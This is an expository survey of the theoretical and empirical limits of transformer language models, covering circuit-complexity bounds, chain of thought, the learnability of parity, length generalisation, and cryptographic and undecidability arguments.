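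The difficulty depends on how the moves combine, not on the number of states. A clock hand with 120 positions has as many states as five cups, but the order of its moves doesn't matter, so a circuit can add them all at once and take the remainder after dividing by 120. With four cups the order does matter, yet the problem is still in TC0. The AND construction fails there because after three levels of nesting the cups always return to their starting positions. Mathematicians call groups of rearrangements with this property solvable, and *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that composition in every solvable group lies in TC0.

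The conditional limit for five cups applies only as the list of rearrangements grows without end. A parallel computer can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results the same way, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a list of 1,024. Xu and Sato (2026) proved in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that looped transformers, which pass their vectors through the same layers repeatedly, can solve every problem in TC1 with a number of loops proportional to log n. TC1 is a class of threshold circuits of logarithmic depth that contains NC1. If each round took three layers, a 60-layer model with wide enough vectors could run twenty rounds, enough for about a million rearrangements. The conditional limit therefore cannot explain why such a model fails on a list of twenty.

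Li and colleagues trained small transformers on freshly generated examples of the five-object problem. Models that answered directly were mostly about 20% accurate, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote down each intermediate arrangement solved the task well. Because the intermediate arrangements also provide more information during training, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict them without being able to read them back before answering. These models still failed, so the extra information alone does not explain the benefit of writing the steps down. The experiment does not establish that no suitable weights exist for answering directly, because on lists of fixed length, training may have failed to find weights that work.

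### Composing functions with few layers

Unlike the TC0 results on the cup problem, bounds based on communication do not depend on a conjecture, because they are derived by counting how much information attention can carry from one part of the prompt to another. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies this idea to questions such as "What is the profession of John's mother?". The prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the profession of each of n possible mothers. Answering requires the composition f(g(x)), where g gives the mother of x and f gives her profession.

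Peng and colleagues split the prompt among three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g and Xavier has the question. Even if Grace tells Xavier everything she knows, he still needs information about f from Faye, who does not know which value he will need. With n possible professions there are n^n possible functions f, so describing one takes n log n bits. If Faye sends fewer, two functions must produce the same message, and Xavier will answer some question incorrectly for at least one of them.

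A single attention layer lets Faye send very little. Each attention head, one of several copies of the mechanism that run in parallel, outputs a weighted average. Faye's share of this average consists of one vector of d numbers for the numerator and one number for the denominator. With H heads and p bits per number, she sends H(d + 1)p bits in all. One layer therefore fails whenever H(d + 1)p < n log n. The chance of an error, averaged over all functions and questions, is at least

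(n log n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log n).

A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry 66,048 bits, so it must fail on some questions once n exceeds about 5,300. At n = 10,000 it gets at least one question in six wrong. The proof holds for any amount of computation after attention, so a larger sub-network there would not help.

A model with a second layer could avoid the problem by finding John's mother in the first layer and her profession in the second. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the bound to deeper models by making the chain of lookups longer. In its task, each lookup uses the result of the one before, and the prompt lists the tables in reverse order, so the table needed last comes first. Language models are decoders, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The positions that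 hold that table therefore cannot use results from the tables that follow it.

Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with L layers cannot solve the L-step version if Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where d is again the size of each head. A decoder with L + 1 layers can solve it with a parameter count that grows only as a power of log n. An encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, needs only about log L layers. The proof relies on the decoder's one-way attention, and Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable bound for encoders would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

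This theorem is unconditional for any fixed number of layers, but it covers only models that are very narrow relative to n. For the layer described above, Hdp is 65,536, or 2^16. With L = 1, the exponent is 1/16, so the bound applies only when n is at least 2^256. With L = 2, n must be at least 2^4,096. Both are far longer than any real prompt. The result proves that an extra layer can make an exponential difference, but it does not predict that any existing model will fail. Peng and colleagues' bound applies at realistic sizes, but only to a single layer. They also argue that deeper transformers cannot perform several elementary computations, but that argument assumes a conjecture about memory that resembles P ≠ NP.

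### What a chain of thought adds

Merrill and Sabharwal note that their theorem, which covers a single prediction, does not cover a decoder that reads its own output. With a chain of thought, a model can solve the cup problem by writing the current arrangement after each rearrangement. Each new arrangement then takes one lookup in the table of 14,400 entries, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the list.

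Li and colleagues turned this into a general construction that evaluates a circuit one gate at a time. The model's position vectors store which gate comes next and which two values it takes as input. Attention fetches those values, the sub-network applies the gate, and the model writes the result as its next token. A chain of T tokens can therefore evaluate any circuit with T gates. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve every problem in P/poly, though the construction may use different weights for each input length.

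The content of the tokens a model writes before its answer matters. In an earlier experiment, a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues use their construction to explain that the dots gave the model more passes but carried no intermediate results.

P/poly includes circuits that nobody could find, so a result for uniform models is more informative. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that decoders with average hard attention, logarithmic precision and polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems in P. The proof simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. At each step, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements to find its position, finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol it wrote. For problems in P, the one-pass limit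 therefore applies only when a transformer cannot write enough tokens before answering. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, so a transformer may still fail to learn them or make errors in execution.

What a transformer can compute depends on its numerical precision and whether it has position information. Ahvonen and colleagues studied encoder–decoder transformers, in which an encoder reads the prompt and a decoder writes the answer. Their models use a single floating-point format and have no information about token positions. The output of such a model either stops or eventually repeats in a cycle. When used as a classifier, the model can use only the number of times each token occurs in the prompt, up to some maximum. It cannot solve the cup problem even with an unlimited chain of thought, because the answer depends on the order of the rearrangements.

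### How many steps a problem needs

The upper bound for a single pass still holds when the model writes a chain of about log n tokens. The number of possible chains of that length is polynomial in n, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one whose tokens all match what the model would have written. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that such chains stay within AC0 for constant precision and within TC0 for fixed-point numbers of logarithmic precision. Unless TC0 equals NC1, the cup problem therefore needs more than a constant multiple of log n tokens, though about n tokens are enough.

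Xu and Sato extended the upper bound to longer chains by cutting them into blocks of log n tokens. A chain of (log n)^k tokens stays within TC^(k−1), the class of threshold circuits whose depth grows like (log n)^(k−1). For k = 2 this is TC1, which contains NC1, so their result does not rule out solving the cup problem with a chain of (log n)² tokens. It implies that the hardest problems in P need chains longer than any fixed power of log n, unless every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits whose depth is bounded by a fixed power of log n.

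Looped transformers can need far fewer iterations than chain of thought because each loop updates all positions at once. Xu and Sato show that the number of loops can grow with a circuit's depth, while the number of tokens in their chain-of-thought construction grows with the circuit's size. For 1,024 rearrangements, that means about ten loops instead of about a thousand tokens. But chain of thought can use random sampling, and Xu and Sato prove that this lets it estimate some counts that are intractable for a deterministic looped model to calculate exactly.

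Some lower bounds on chain length do not depend on unproven conjectures. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, decoders with average hard attention and logarithmic precision that write a number of tokens proportional to the input length n can solve only problems that take at most quadratic time. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, guarantees that some problems can be solved in cubic time but not in quadratic time. To solve these problems, such decoders need chains that grow faster than n. The theorem does not show that any familiar task is among them.

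Proving bounds for specific tasks usually requires a simpler model. Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer needs far more tokens when a question composes many functions instead of two. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite Bavandpour and colleagues, who derived minimum chain lengths for several natural problems with hard attention. For softmax models with many layers, the general bounds leave a wide gap between the number of tokens known to be enough and the number known to be necessary.

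### A single transformer and an agent with memory

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed finite precision is not Turing complete, even with chain of thought. The result concerns one fixed transformer on inputs of unlimited length, rather than a family of growing transformers.

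Their proof applies to any task in which repeating part of the input keeps changing the answer. Arithmetic is one such task, since each additional "+ 1" in 1 + 1 + 1 changes the sum. In a fixed number format, the model's encoding of positions eventually repeats and very small attention weights round to zero, so beyond some length the model can no longer distinguish the inputs.

With infinite precision, the result needs further conditions. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one token other than the last alters the output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers, and this bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. A model that must always prefer the right token by some fixed margin therefore fails on long enough inputs whenever one early token can change the answer. They also prove that, without the margin requirement, training produces a suitable model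 with probability zero if the trained weights have a continuous distribution and the model may use only a limited number of different chains for each input. Whether an infinitely precise transformer is Turing complete without such conditions remains open.

An agent with external memory avoids the limit. For any Turing machine, Qiao and colleagues construct an agent that simulates one step of the machine in each cycle. One transformer decides what to do next, another carries out the step, and simple tools read and write the memory. The transformers' precision depends on the machine but not on input length, because the growing record of the computation is stored in the external memory.

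Qiao and colleagues also tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. Each model was tested both in a single response, with written reasoning allowed, and as an agent that replaced one operation at a time with its result. At 30 operators, accuracy was higher with the agent by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. Across all expressions, GLM4.5-air made 341 mathematical errors in single responses and 126 as an agent, but failures such as invalid formats and cut-off outputs rose from 11 to 90.

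These gains do not confirm the theorem. Finite precision is unlikely to cause the errors, because a model can easily represent positions in expressions with only 30 operators. A simpler explanation is that the agent makes fewer execution errors, because it receives a shorter expression after each step and the tools copy the rest exactly.

### The "Hallucination Stations" argument

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, draw a much broader conclusion from the number of operations a model performs. They estimate that a model uses about N²d operations to compute a response, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of the model's vectors. They argue that a model cannot correctly perform a task that needs more operations than this, and that a second model cannot check the result either. They claim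 as a theorem that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task of size n < N whose complexity is n³ or higher. Their proof cites the time hierarchy theorem.

The proof depends on the assumption that a whole response takes only as many operations as one pass. Sikka and Sikka report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token input, or about two operations per token for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights. At the same rate, writing a thousand tokens of reasoning would add more than six trillion operations. The total depends on the length of the output as well as the prompt, and N²d does not limit the output's length. With polynomially many tokens, suitable transformers can solve every problem in P, including those that take cubic time.

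Even for a single pass, several of the examples do not support the claim. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications, but the prompt has to contain 2n² numbers. Its length N is therefore at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. Sikka and Sikka also say that a model cannot work out how many strings of length k can be formed from n tokens, because listing them takes n^k steps, but the count is n^k and can be calculated without listing the strings.

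Counting operations also fails to capture the limit that fixed depth places on a single pass. The loop for the cup problem needs only n table lookups, far fewer than N²d operations. But the lookups depend on one another, so one pass of fixed depth cannot solve the problem at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

Matrix multiplication is a counterexample to the assumption, used in the argument about checking, that verifying an answer takes at least as long as finding it. To check whether C equals AB, one can choose a random vector v of zeros and ones and compare A(Bv) with Cv. This takes about 3n² multiplications, and a wrong C passes with probability at most one half. Twenty repetitions reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million.

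Sikka and Sikka's other example is verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. They rule out any method better than comparing all of the roughly 10^17 possible routes. But a standard method that stores the best partial routes in a table needs only about 400 million steps (20² × 2^20). That method still takes exponential time, so checking does become infeasible with enough cities. This difficulty affects every known algorithm, regardless of how much computation a forward pass performs.

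Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit they describe, partly because each token still comes from the same basic operation. But a processor also runs long computations by repeating a fixed set of simple instructions. Their other reason is that the token budget is too small for many complex tasks, which is correct for tasks that need more tokens than the budget allows. They cite the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which n disks take at least 2^n − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, which fit into a long response. Twenty take 1,048,575, too many for any solver to write out in 100,000 tokens.

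## Functions that training does not find

Parity is 1 if a string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A threshold circuit can compute it in a few layers. For each odd number k, one gate tests whether the string has at least k ones and another tests whether it has at least k + 1. The parity is 1 if, for some odd k, the first gate outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Parity is therefore in TC0, so the upper bound for a single forward pass does not exclude it.

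Transformers fail at parity because training does not find a solution, even though one exists. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites a transformer for parity that David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed by hand in 2022, but they could not reach such a solution by gradient descent. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, learn parity easily and also solve strings longer than those in training.

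### Sensitivity to single bits

Hahn and Rofin use average sensitivity to explain the difficulty. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function on strings of n bits is the number of bits in a string whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of parity is n. When n is odd, flipping a bit changes the majority only if the other n − 1 bits split evenly between zeros and ones. With three bits, this happens half the time, so the average sensitivity of majority is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. For larger n, it is close to √(2n/π).

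| Length n | Parity | Majority | Value of the first bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 25 | 25 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 101 | 101 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 10,001 | 10,001 | 80 | 1 |

High sensitivity is awkward for attention. When attention averages over n positions, flipping one bit shifts the average by only about 1/n, yet for parity this tiny shift has to reverse the output. Layer normalisation, a standard part of a transformer, can supply the necessary magnification. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so if the entries are nearly equal, it enlarges the small differences between them. Hahn and Rofin take the largest magnification in each layer and multiply these together to get the "blowup" for an input. They prove that

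C · (average of blowup²) ≥ as_n/√(n log n) − H/n,

where as_n is the average sensitivity at length n, H is the number of attention heads and C depends on the size of the weights. For parity, the first term on the right is √(n/log n), which grows without limit, so longer strings require larger weights or more magnification. For majority it does not grow.

Solutions that rely on strong magnification are fragile because they need vector entries that almost cancel, and a small random change to the weights upsets the cancellation. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output after adding a random vector of length ρ to the weights. For a model that outputs +1 or −1, they prove that on long enough inputs the sharpness is at least roughly as_n/n, where as_n is the function's average sensitivity, however small ρ is, apart from a correction that is tiny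 for wide models. For parity this ratio is 1, which is the squared error of a model that always outputs 0. For majority the ratio shrinks towards zero, so the theorem does not rule out solutions with low sharpness.

The loss landscape assigns each setting of the weights its error on the task. A solution for parity on long strings lies in a very narrow minimum of this landscape. Nearby settings compute much less sensitive functions, as do nearly all random settings, and gradient descent starts from a random one. The theorem describes the landscape and not the path of training, so it does not prove that gradient descent fails to find the solution. It also covers only encoders, and only in the limit of long inputs.

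Hahn and Rofin's experiments support the link at short lengths. They trained small encoders on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In 39 runs that learned parity at length 25, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero. But Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not learn the function, so the results do not show how often training succeeds.

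The same preference affects what a model does on unseen inputs. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function. The models then labelled the remaining strings using a less sensitive function than the true one.

Multiplication and finding the median, like parity, combine low circuit depth with high sensitivity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), by Bavandpour and colleagues, identifies both as tasks in TC0 whose sensitivity grows in proportion to n. A chain of thought avoids the problem for parity because each step depends on only a few tokens.

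### What a gradient reveals about a hidden parity

In a harder version of the task, only some of the d bits count towards the parity, and the learner must work out which ones from random strings and their labels. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves that the gradient contains almost no information about the hidden subset.

With squared-error loss, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is the average over inputs x of h(x)g(x), where h(x) is the correct label, +1 or −1, and g(x) is the rate at which the network's output changes with the weights. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated, and g cannot correlate strongly with many of them. The squared correlations of g with all 2^d parities add up to at most G², the average of g². For a randomly chosen target parity, the expected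 square of this part of the gradient is therefore at most G²/2^d.

With 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion, so the typical signal is at most about 1/33,000 of G. Distinguishing an average that small from sampling noise takes on the order of a billion examples. The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help. In an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues with around 30 bits, a network that could represent every parity did no better than guessing.

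Theorists express this limit in the statistical-query model, where a learner requests averages over the data instead of seeing individual examples. Each average comes with an error of up to τ. This also describes training with slightly inaccurate gradients fairly well. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the resulting bound for learning a parity of k hidden bits out of n. With T queries, T/τ² must be at least a constant times n^k, which is hardly better than trying every subset of k bits. For n = 50, there are 19,600 subsets of three bits and about ten billion subsets of ten.

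This argument and the one about sensitivity concern different tasks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that their task is hard because the subset is unknown, so their proof does not apply to the parity of all the bits. The sensitivity argument does not apply to a hidden parity of three bits, because its average sensitivity is only 3, whatever the length of the string.

A different learner, Gaussian elimination, can find a hidden parity quickly, because each labelled string is a linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits belong to the subset. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) notes that this method needs a number of examples proportional to d and about d³ steps, or 27,000 steps for 30 bits. The paper's own theorem extends the impossibility result from ideal averages to finite training sets, but it still assumes that the gradients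 contain tiny worst-case errors and that the model processes each example separately.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), by Abbe and Sandon, proves that even gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if each update uses few enough examples and the initial weights are carefully designed without reference to the target. The obstacle is therefore averaging gradients over many examples, which destroys the information that Gaussian elimination uses.

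### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson directly compared theory with practice. They used seven theories of what transformers can do to predict whether each of 19 tasks would be easy or hard, proving new results where the literature had gaps. Six of the theories concern what a transformer can represent in one pass, and the seventh, the sensitivity theory, concerns learning.

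The tasks include parity, majority, looking up a symbol by its position, functions of two or three fixed positions, binary addition and matching brackets. They also include graph problems and "k-hop induction", in which the model repeatedly finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol after it.

The comparison has three parts:

- **Same length.** Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers with 4 layers and vectors of 256 numbers on inputs of size 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256, using between 256 and 65,536 distinct examples. Every run took 2,048 training steps, and they repeated each setting with five random seeds, for 5,100 runs in all. A task counted as easy if at least one run at size 256 reached 90% accuracy, on a scale where the best constant answer scores 0%.
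- **Longer inputs.** They trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256. They tried three model sizes with nine position encodings, the methods by which a transformer represents where each token stands. One successful seed in one of these 27 configurations was enough for an "easy" grade.
- **Pretrained models.** They gave five language models, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5, a description of each task and three solved examples. The inputs had sizes from 8 to 128, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

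The table shows how many predictions matched the outcome. The last row shows the score of a rule that predicts failure on every task.

| Theory | What it assumes or measures | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Pretrained models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention selects one earlier position, and the model cannot count in cycles | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Constant-depth circuits without threshold gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
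| TC0 | Constant-depth circuits with threshold gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Programs that move information only by counting earlier tokens | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, with unlimited computation in between | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | A fixed amount of information passes from the earlier part of the input to the later part | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Average sensitivity that grows in proportion to n makes a task hard | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
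| Always "hard" | | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP has the most matches in every column, though sensitivity has a higher match rate on longer inputs for the few tasks it covers. TC0 and MPC do worse than the constant rule everywhere. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the comparison counts a TC0 upper bound's failure to rule out a task as a prediction of success. On pretrained models, no theory does better than the constant rule, since those models passed only two of the 17 tasks. Altabaa and colleagues likewise find that predictions of failure are much more reliable than predictions of success.

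Several of the mismatches point to specific gaps in the theories. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO model attention as selecting particular positions, so they predict that majority is hard. Yet small transformers learned it and still solved it at eight times the training length. C-RASP cannot look up a token by its content, so it predicts that one-hop induction is hard. Small transformers learned that too, and 5 of the 27 configurations still solved it at size 256. Two-hop induction was much harder, and the transformers succeeded only at size 8. No run in the same-length experiment learned three-hop induction.

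Parities of two or three fixed positions were learnable, which is consistent with the statistical-query bound for so few bits. But at each size from 64 up, at most one run in 25 succeeded. With 256 positions, there are 32,640 possible pairs to distinguish.

The pretrained models failed at majority on long inputs, although much smaller specialised models learned it. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, it solved most tasks up to size 128, including parity, so its failures without reasoning do not reflect a general inability to do these tasks.

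### Correct predictions with the wrong cause

The star-free, AC0 and C-RASP results all correctly predict that transformers fail at parity. Their explanation is that no single transformer of the assumed kind can represent parity at every length. If that caused the observed failures, models should still learn parity at one short length, where no such theorem applies.

Altabaa and colleagues found the opposite. At size 8 with 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data was only 49.7% to 59.1% across the five seeds, where guessing gives 50%. There are 256 strings of eight bits, so each one occurred about 256 times in the training set. The training data contained all the information needed, and a small lookup table would have been enough to solve the task. Training did not find such a solution, so the failure came from optimisation.

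Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the true mechanism. But the sharpness theorem concerns long inputs, and this failure occurred at only eight bits. Hahn and Rofin's encoders sometimes learned parity at length 25, so something in the October 2026 training procedure, such as the number of steps or the learning rate, probably contributed to the failure. The sensitivity theory may also have predicted the failure correctly while explaining only part of it.

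The distinction matters for fixing such a failure because better training on the same architecture may remove a learning limit. Edge existence, another of the 19 tasks, is an example. The model reads a list of directed edges and decides whether a particular edge was in it. Small transformers failed at this simple lookup when trained only on whether the final answer was right. When training also marked each edge in the list as equal or unequal to the queried one, models solved the task at every size except 128, where the best seed reached 87%. One configuration trained on sizes up to 32 still worked at 256.

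Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the original failure was a failure to learn. But the second version also put the queried edge before the list, so the model could compare each edge with it while reading. A decoder cannot do this if the query comes last. The experiment does not separate the effect of the extra labels from that of the new order. Pretrained models solved the original order without reasoning, so large transformers can at least represent that version.

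Some tasks are learnable but need far more data than their structure suggests. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch with the LLaMA architecture on a task in which the last two letters of one word give the first two letters of the next. The model had to follow this chain of words and output the right-hand neighbour of each word in it. It learned sub-tasks such as copying and matching, but then needed about a million examples of the full task, roughly ten times the total for all the sub-tasks. Training on the sub-tasks alongside the full task did not help significantly.

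A simple search program that had the sub-tasks as building blocks found the solution from a single example. A smaller transformer with extra training signals for intermediate results needed 300,000 examples, and the larger model without those signals still scored 0% with that many. The data contained the necessary information, but the usual training objective made poor use of it.

### Shortcuts that stop at the training length

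A model can also learn a procedure that gives correct answers at every training length but fails on longer inputs. Suppose a transformer solves parity by measuring the share of ones, converting it to a count and looking up the count in a table stored in its weights. If the training strings had at most 32 bits, training would not determine the table's entry for 33 ones, so the model would pass every test up to 32 bits without having learned parity.

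Shortcuts can be more elaborate than a table. An automaton is a machine that updates a stored state as it reads, and Bingbin Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that shallow transformers can simulate automata without following the updates one by one. For the cup problem, a model might repeatedly combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, which takes five rounds for a list of 32. A list of 64 needs a sixth round, so a model with only enough layers for five will fail.

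Transformers can learn to match brackets in long strings, but training on short strings does not lead them to a general procedure that also works on long ones. When the nesting was at most four levels deep, transformers trained and tested at the same size solved the task at every size up to 256 bracket pairs. None of the 27 configurations trained on at most 32 pairs still solved it at 256.

Failure on longer inputs does not by itself show that a model learned a shortcut, because a sound procedure may also fail when inputs contain positions whose encodings were absent from training. Altabaa and colleagues found that no single position encoding worked across all tasks. Fixed sinusoidal encodings extended lookups to longer inputs, relative-distance encodings did so for one-hop induction, and matching one type of bracket at unlimited depth worked only without any position encoding.

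For sensitive functions, Hahn and Rofin's theorem also implies that even if training approaches a solution that is correct at every length, any small deviation from its weights leads to errors on long enough inputs.

### A barrier for chains of thought

With suitable weights and enough output tokens, a transformer can solve every problem in P. But in training, the model sees chains of thought only up to some length. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) study which problems a model can learn from short chains of thought and still solve when they need longer ones.

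Their analysis replaces gradient descent with an idealised learner. Given all correct chains up to length n, the learner selects a transformer that reproduces them, favouring simple models whose operations do not depend on absolute position. Earlier work had shown that this learner eventually generalises to longer inputs on tasks that a C-RASP program can express. Kraus and colleagues proved that if such a program, extended with some positional information, can write the chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem, then the problem is in TC0. For a problem outside TC0, the idealised learner will keep failing at some longer test lengths, however long its training chains become.

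The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of tokens and standard position encodings. Under these conditions, chain of thought can help a model represent a solution without helping it learn one that works at every length. The cup problem is an example, provided TC0 differs from NC1. Suitable weights exist for lists of any length, but the idealised learner will not reliably find them from short lists.

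Copying arbitrary strings and retrieving the latest of several values cause the difficulty. Suppose a chain records that cell 7 contains 0, then 1, then 0 again. A program that only counts can find that "cell 7 = 0" occurs twice and "cell 7 = 1" once, but these counts do not determine which came last.

Kraus and colleagues avoid both problems by changing how the chain records the computation. They give each cell a signpost token, a unique label that appears next to the cell's content in the input and again whenever the chain refers to that cell. The model can then find a cell by matching its label. The chain also records changes instead of values, such as "0 to 1" and later "1 to 0". A cell that starts at 0 contains 1 exactly when its changes to 1 outnumber its changes to 0, so a program can find its value by counting. With both techniques and an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised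 learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine. The chain's length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can teach a transformer to solve the five-object problem at greater lengths. Kraus and colleagues point out that this proof also uses a growing set of tokens to identify the individual steps, which makes it consistent with the barrier.

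They tested the idea on small transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on inputs up to length 30 and tested on inputs up to length 60. On the five-object problem, signposts alone extended the solution to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved it further. Signposts also helped with evaluating logical formulas.

Parity lies in TC0, so it needs no signposts, but the format of the chain of thought still mattered. An ordinary step-by-step chain failed on longer strings. In a better format, the model alternated "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it had written one more word than there were ones in the input. The last word was its answer. This format depends only on counts, and it worked on strings up to twice the training length.

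These results come from the three best seeds for each format, which Kraus and colleagues chose using validation data that included longer inputs, so they show what is achievable rather than typical. The TC0 barrier cannot explain why the ordinary parity chain fails, because parity is in TC0. Kraus and colleagues calculate that, for a real model with a finite context window, half as many signposts as the window's length would be enough. It remains open whether models can reliably learn the method at that scale through ordinary training.

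The barrier also depends on how closely the idealised learner resembles real training. In the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues, some models extended one-hop induction to size 256, although plain C-RASP cannot express the task. This does not contradict the theorem, because those models used encodings of relative distance, which plain C-RASP does not include. Still, if plain C-RASP cannot express a task, that is only weak evidence that models will fail to extend it to longer inputs.

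### Functions that no efficient learner can acquire

A better learner can overcome many of the limits described so far. For example, Gaussian elimination finds a hidden parity that gradient descent misses. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, Gaussian elimination fails, and no known method finds the parity in polynomial time. Some functions may therefore be easy to compute but infeasible for any algorithm to learn from examples.

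Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that such functions exist if certain cryptographic systems are secure. Their paper, *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, turns codes into learning problems. One of these codes is RSA, which has a public key for encryption and a secret key for decryption. In a toy version, the public key consists of the modulus 33 and the exponent 3. To encrypt 5, one computes 5³ = 125 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 26. To decrypt 26, one uses the secret exponent 7 and divides 26⁷ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5, the original number.

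A learner could be trained to decide whether an encrypted number is odd, using examples such as "26: odd", where 26 is the number after encryption. Anyone who has the public key can produce as many of these examples as they like by choosing numbers and encrypting them. If an efficient learner could use them to predict new answers noticeably better than chance, an eavesdropper could run the same learner and break the code. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible for RSA with large keys. However, a short program that contains the secret exponent can compute every answer quickly.

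Kearns and Valiant also showed that these functions can be simple enough for a threshold circuit of constant depth to compute. They did this by including the successive squares of the encrypted number in each input, which reduces the work left to do. The TC0 bound on a forward pass therefore does not rule these functions out. The hardness result holds however the learner stores what it has learned, so it applies to neural networks with any architecture and any efficient training method.

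A model's failure to decrypt messages that all use one fixed key is a learning limit. A feasible algorithm exists, and a small enough set of weights could contain it. The only obstacle is that finding the key from examples is intractable. In the general problem of decrypting messages without the key, the key changes from case to case, so the solver has to break the code each time.

Thomm and colleagues use a related construction based on NP-hard problems. They hide a combinatorial puzzle in a training set so that its solution determines the answers in the test set. A learner with unlimited time could solve the puzzle from a few examples. The computing time of gradient descent grows only polynomially with the amount of data, so if P ≠ NP, gradient descent cannot always generalise from so few examples. For any power k, they prove that there are series of such datasets in which networks that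 memorise their examples need on the order of n^k times more data on the nth dataset than an optimal learner does.

Both results concern functions or datasets that researchers designed to be hard, and neither shows that an everyday task has this structure. The cryptographic result requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and it concerns ordinary computers, since a large quantum computer could break RSA. It also applies only to learning from examples. A learner given the two prime factors of the modulus could calculate the secret exponent directly, without any examples.

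## Tasks with no feasible algorithm

Decrypting messages that share one secret key is hard to learn but easy for a program that contains the key. Other tasks have no feasible algorithm, so no training method or architecture could supply one. These tasks differ in how many of their inputs are hard, and therefore in how often a model must fail.

| Kind of problem | Example | Where a program that always answers must fail | What the result assumes |
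|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidable | Deciding whether one logical statement follows from another | On infinitely many inputs, which may be rare | Nothing |
| NP-hard in the worst case | 3-SAT | On infinitely many inputs, which may be rare | P ≠ NP |
| Hard on average | Proving that a random 3-SAT formula has no solution | On a sizeable share of inputs from one distribution | A conjecture about that problem |
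| Cryptographic | Decrypting a message without the key | On nearly all random inputs | The cipher is secure |

### Undecidable problems

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the example of entailment in first-order logic, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another. A program can search through all possible proofs in order of length, and it will eventually find one if the statement follows. Otherwise the search may never end, and no algorithm can detect this in every case.

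Any program that always stops with an answer to an undecidable problem gets infinitely many instances wrong. If it got only finitely many wrong, a table could correct them, and the corrected program would decide the problem. But these instances may be rare, so undecidability alone implies nothing about a model's error rate.

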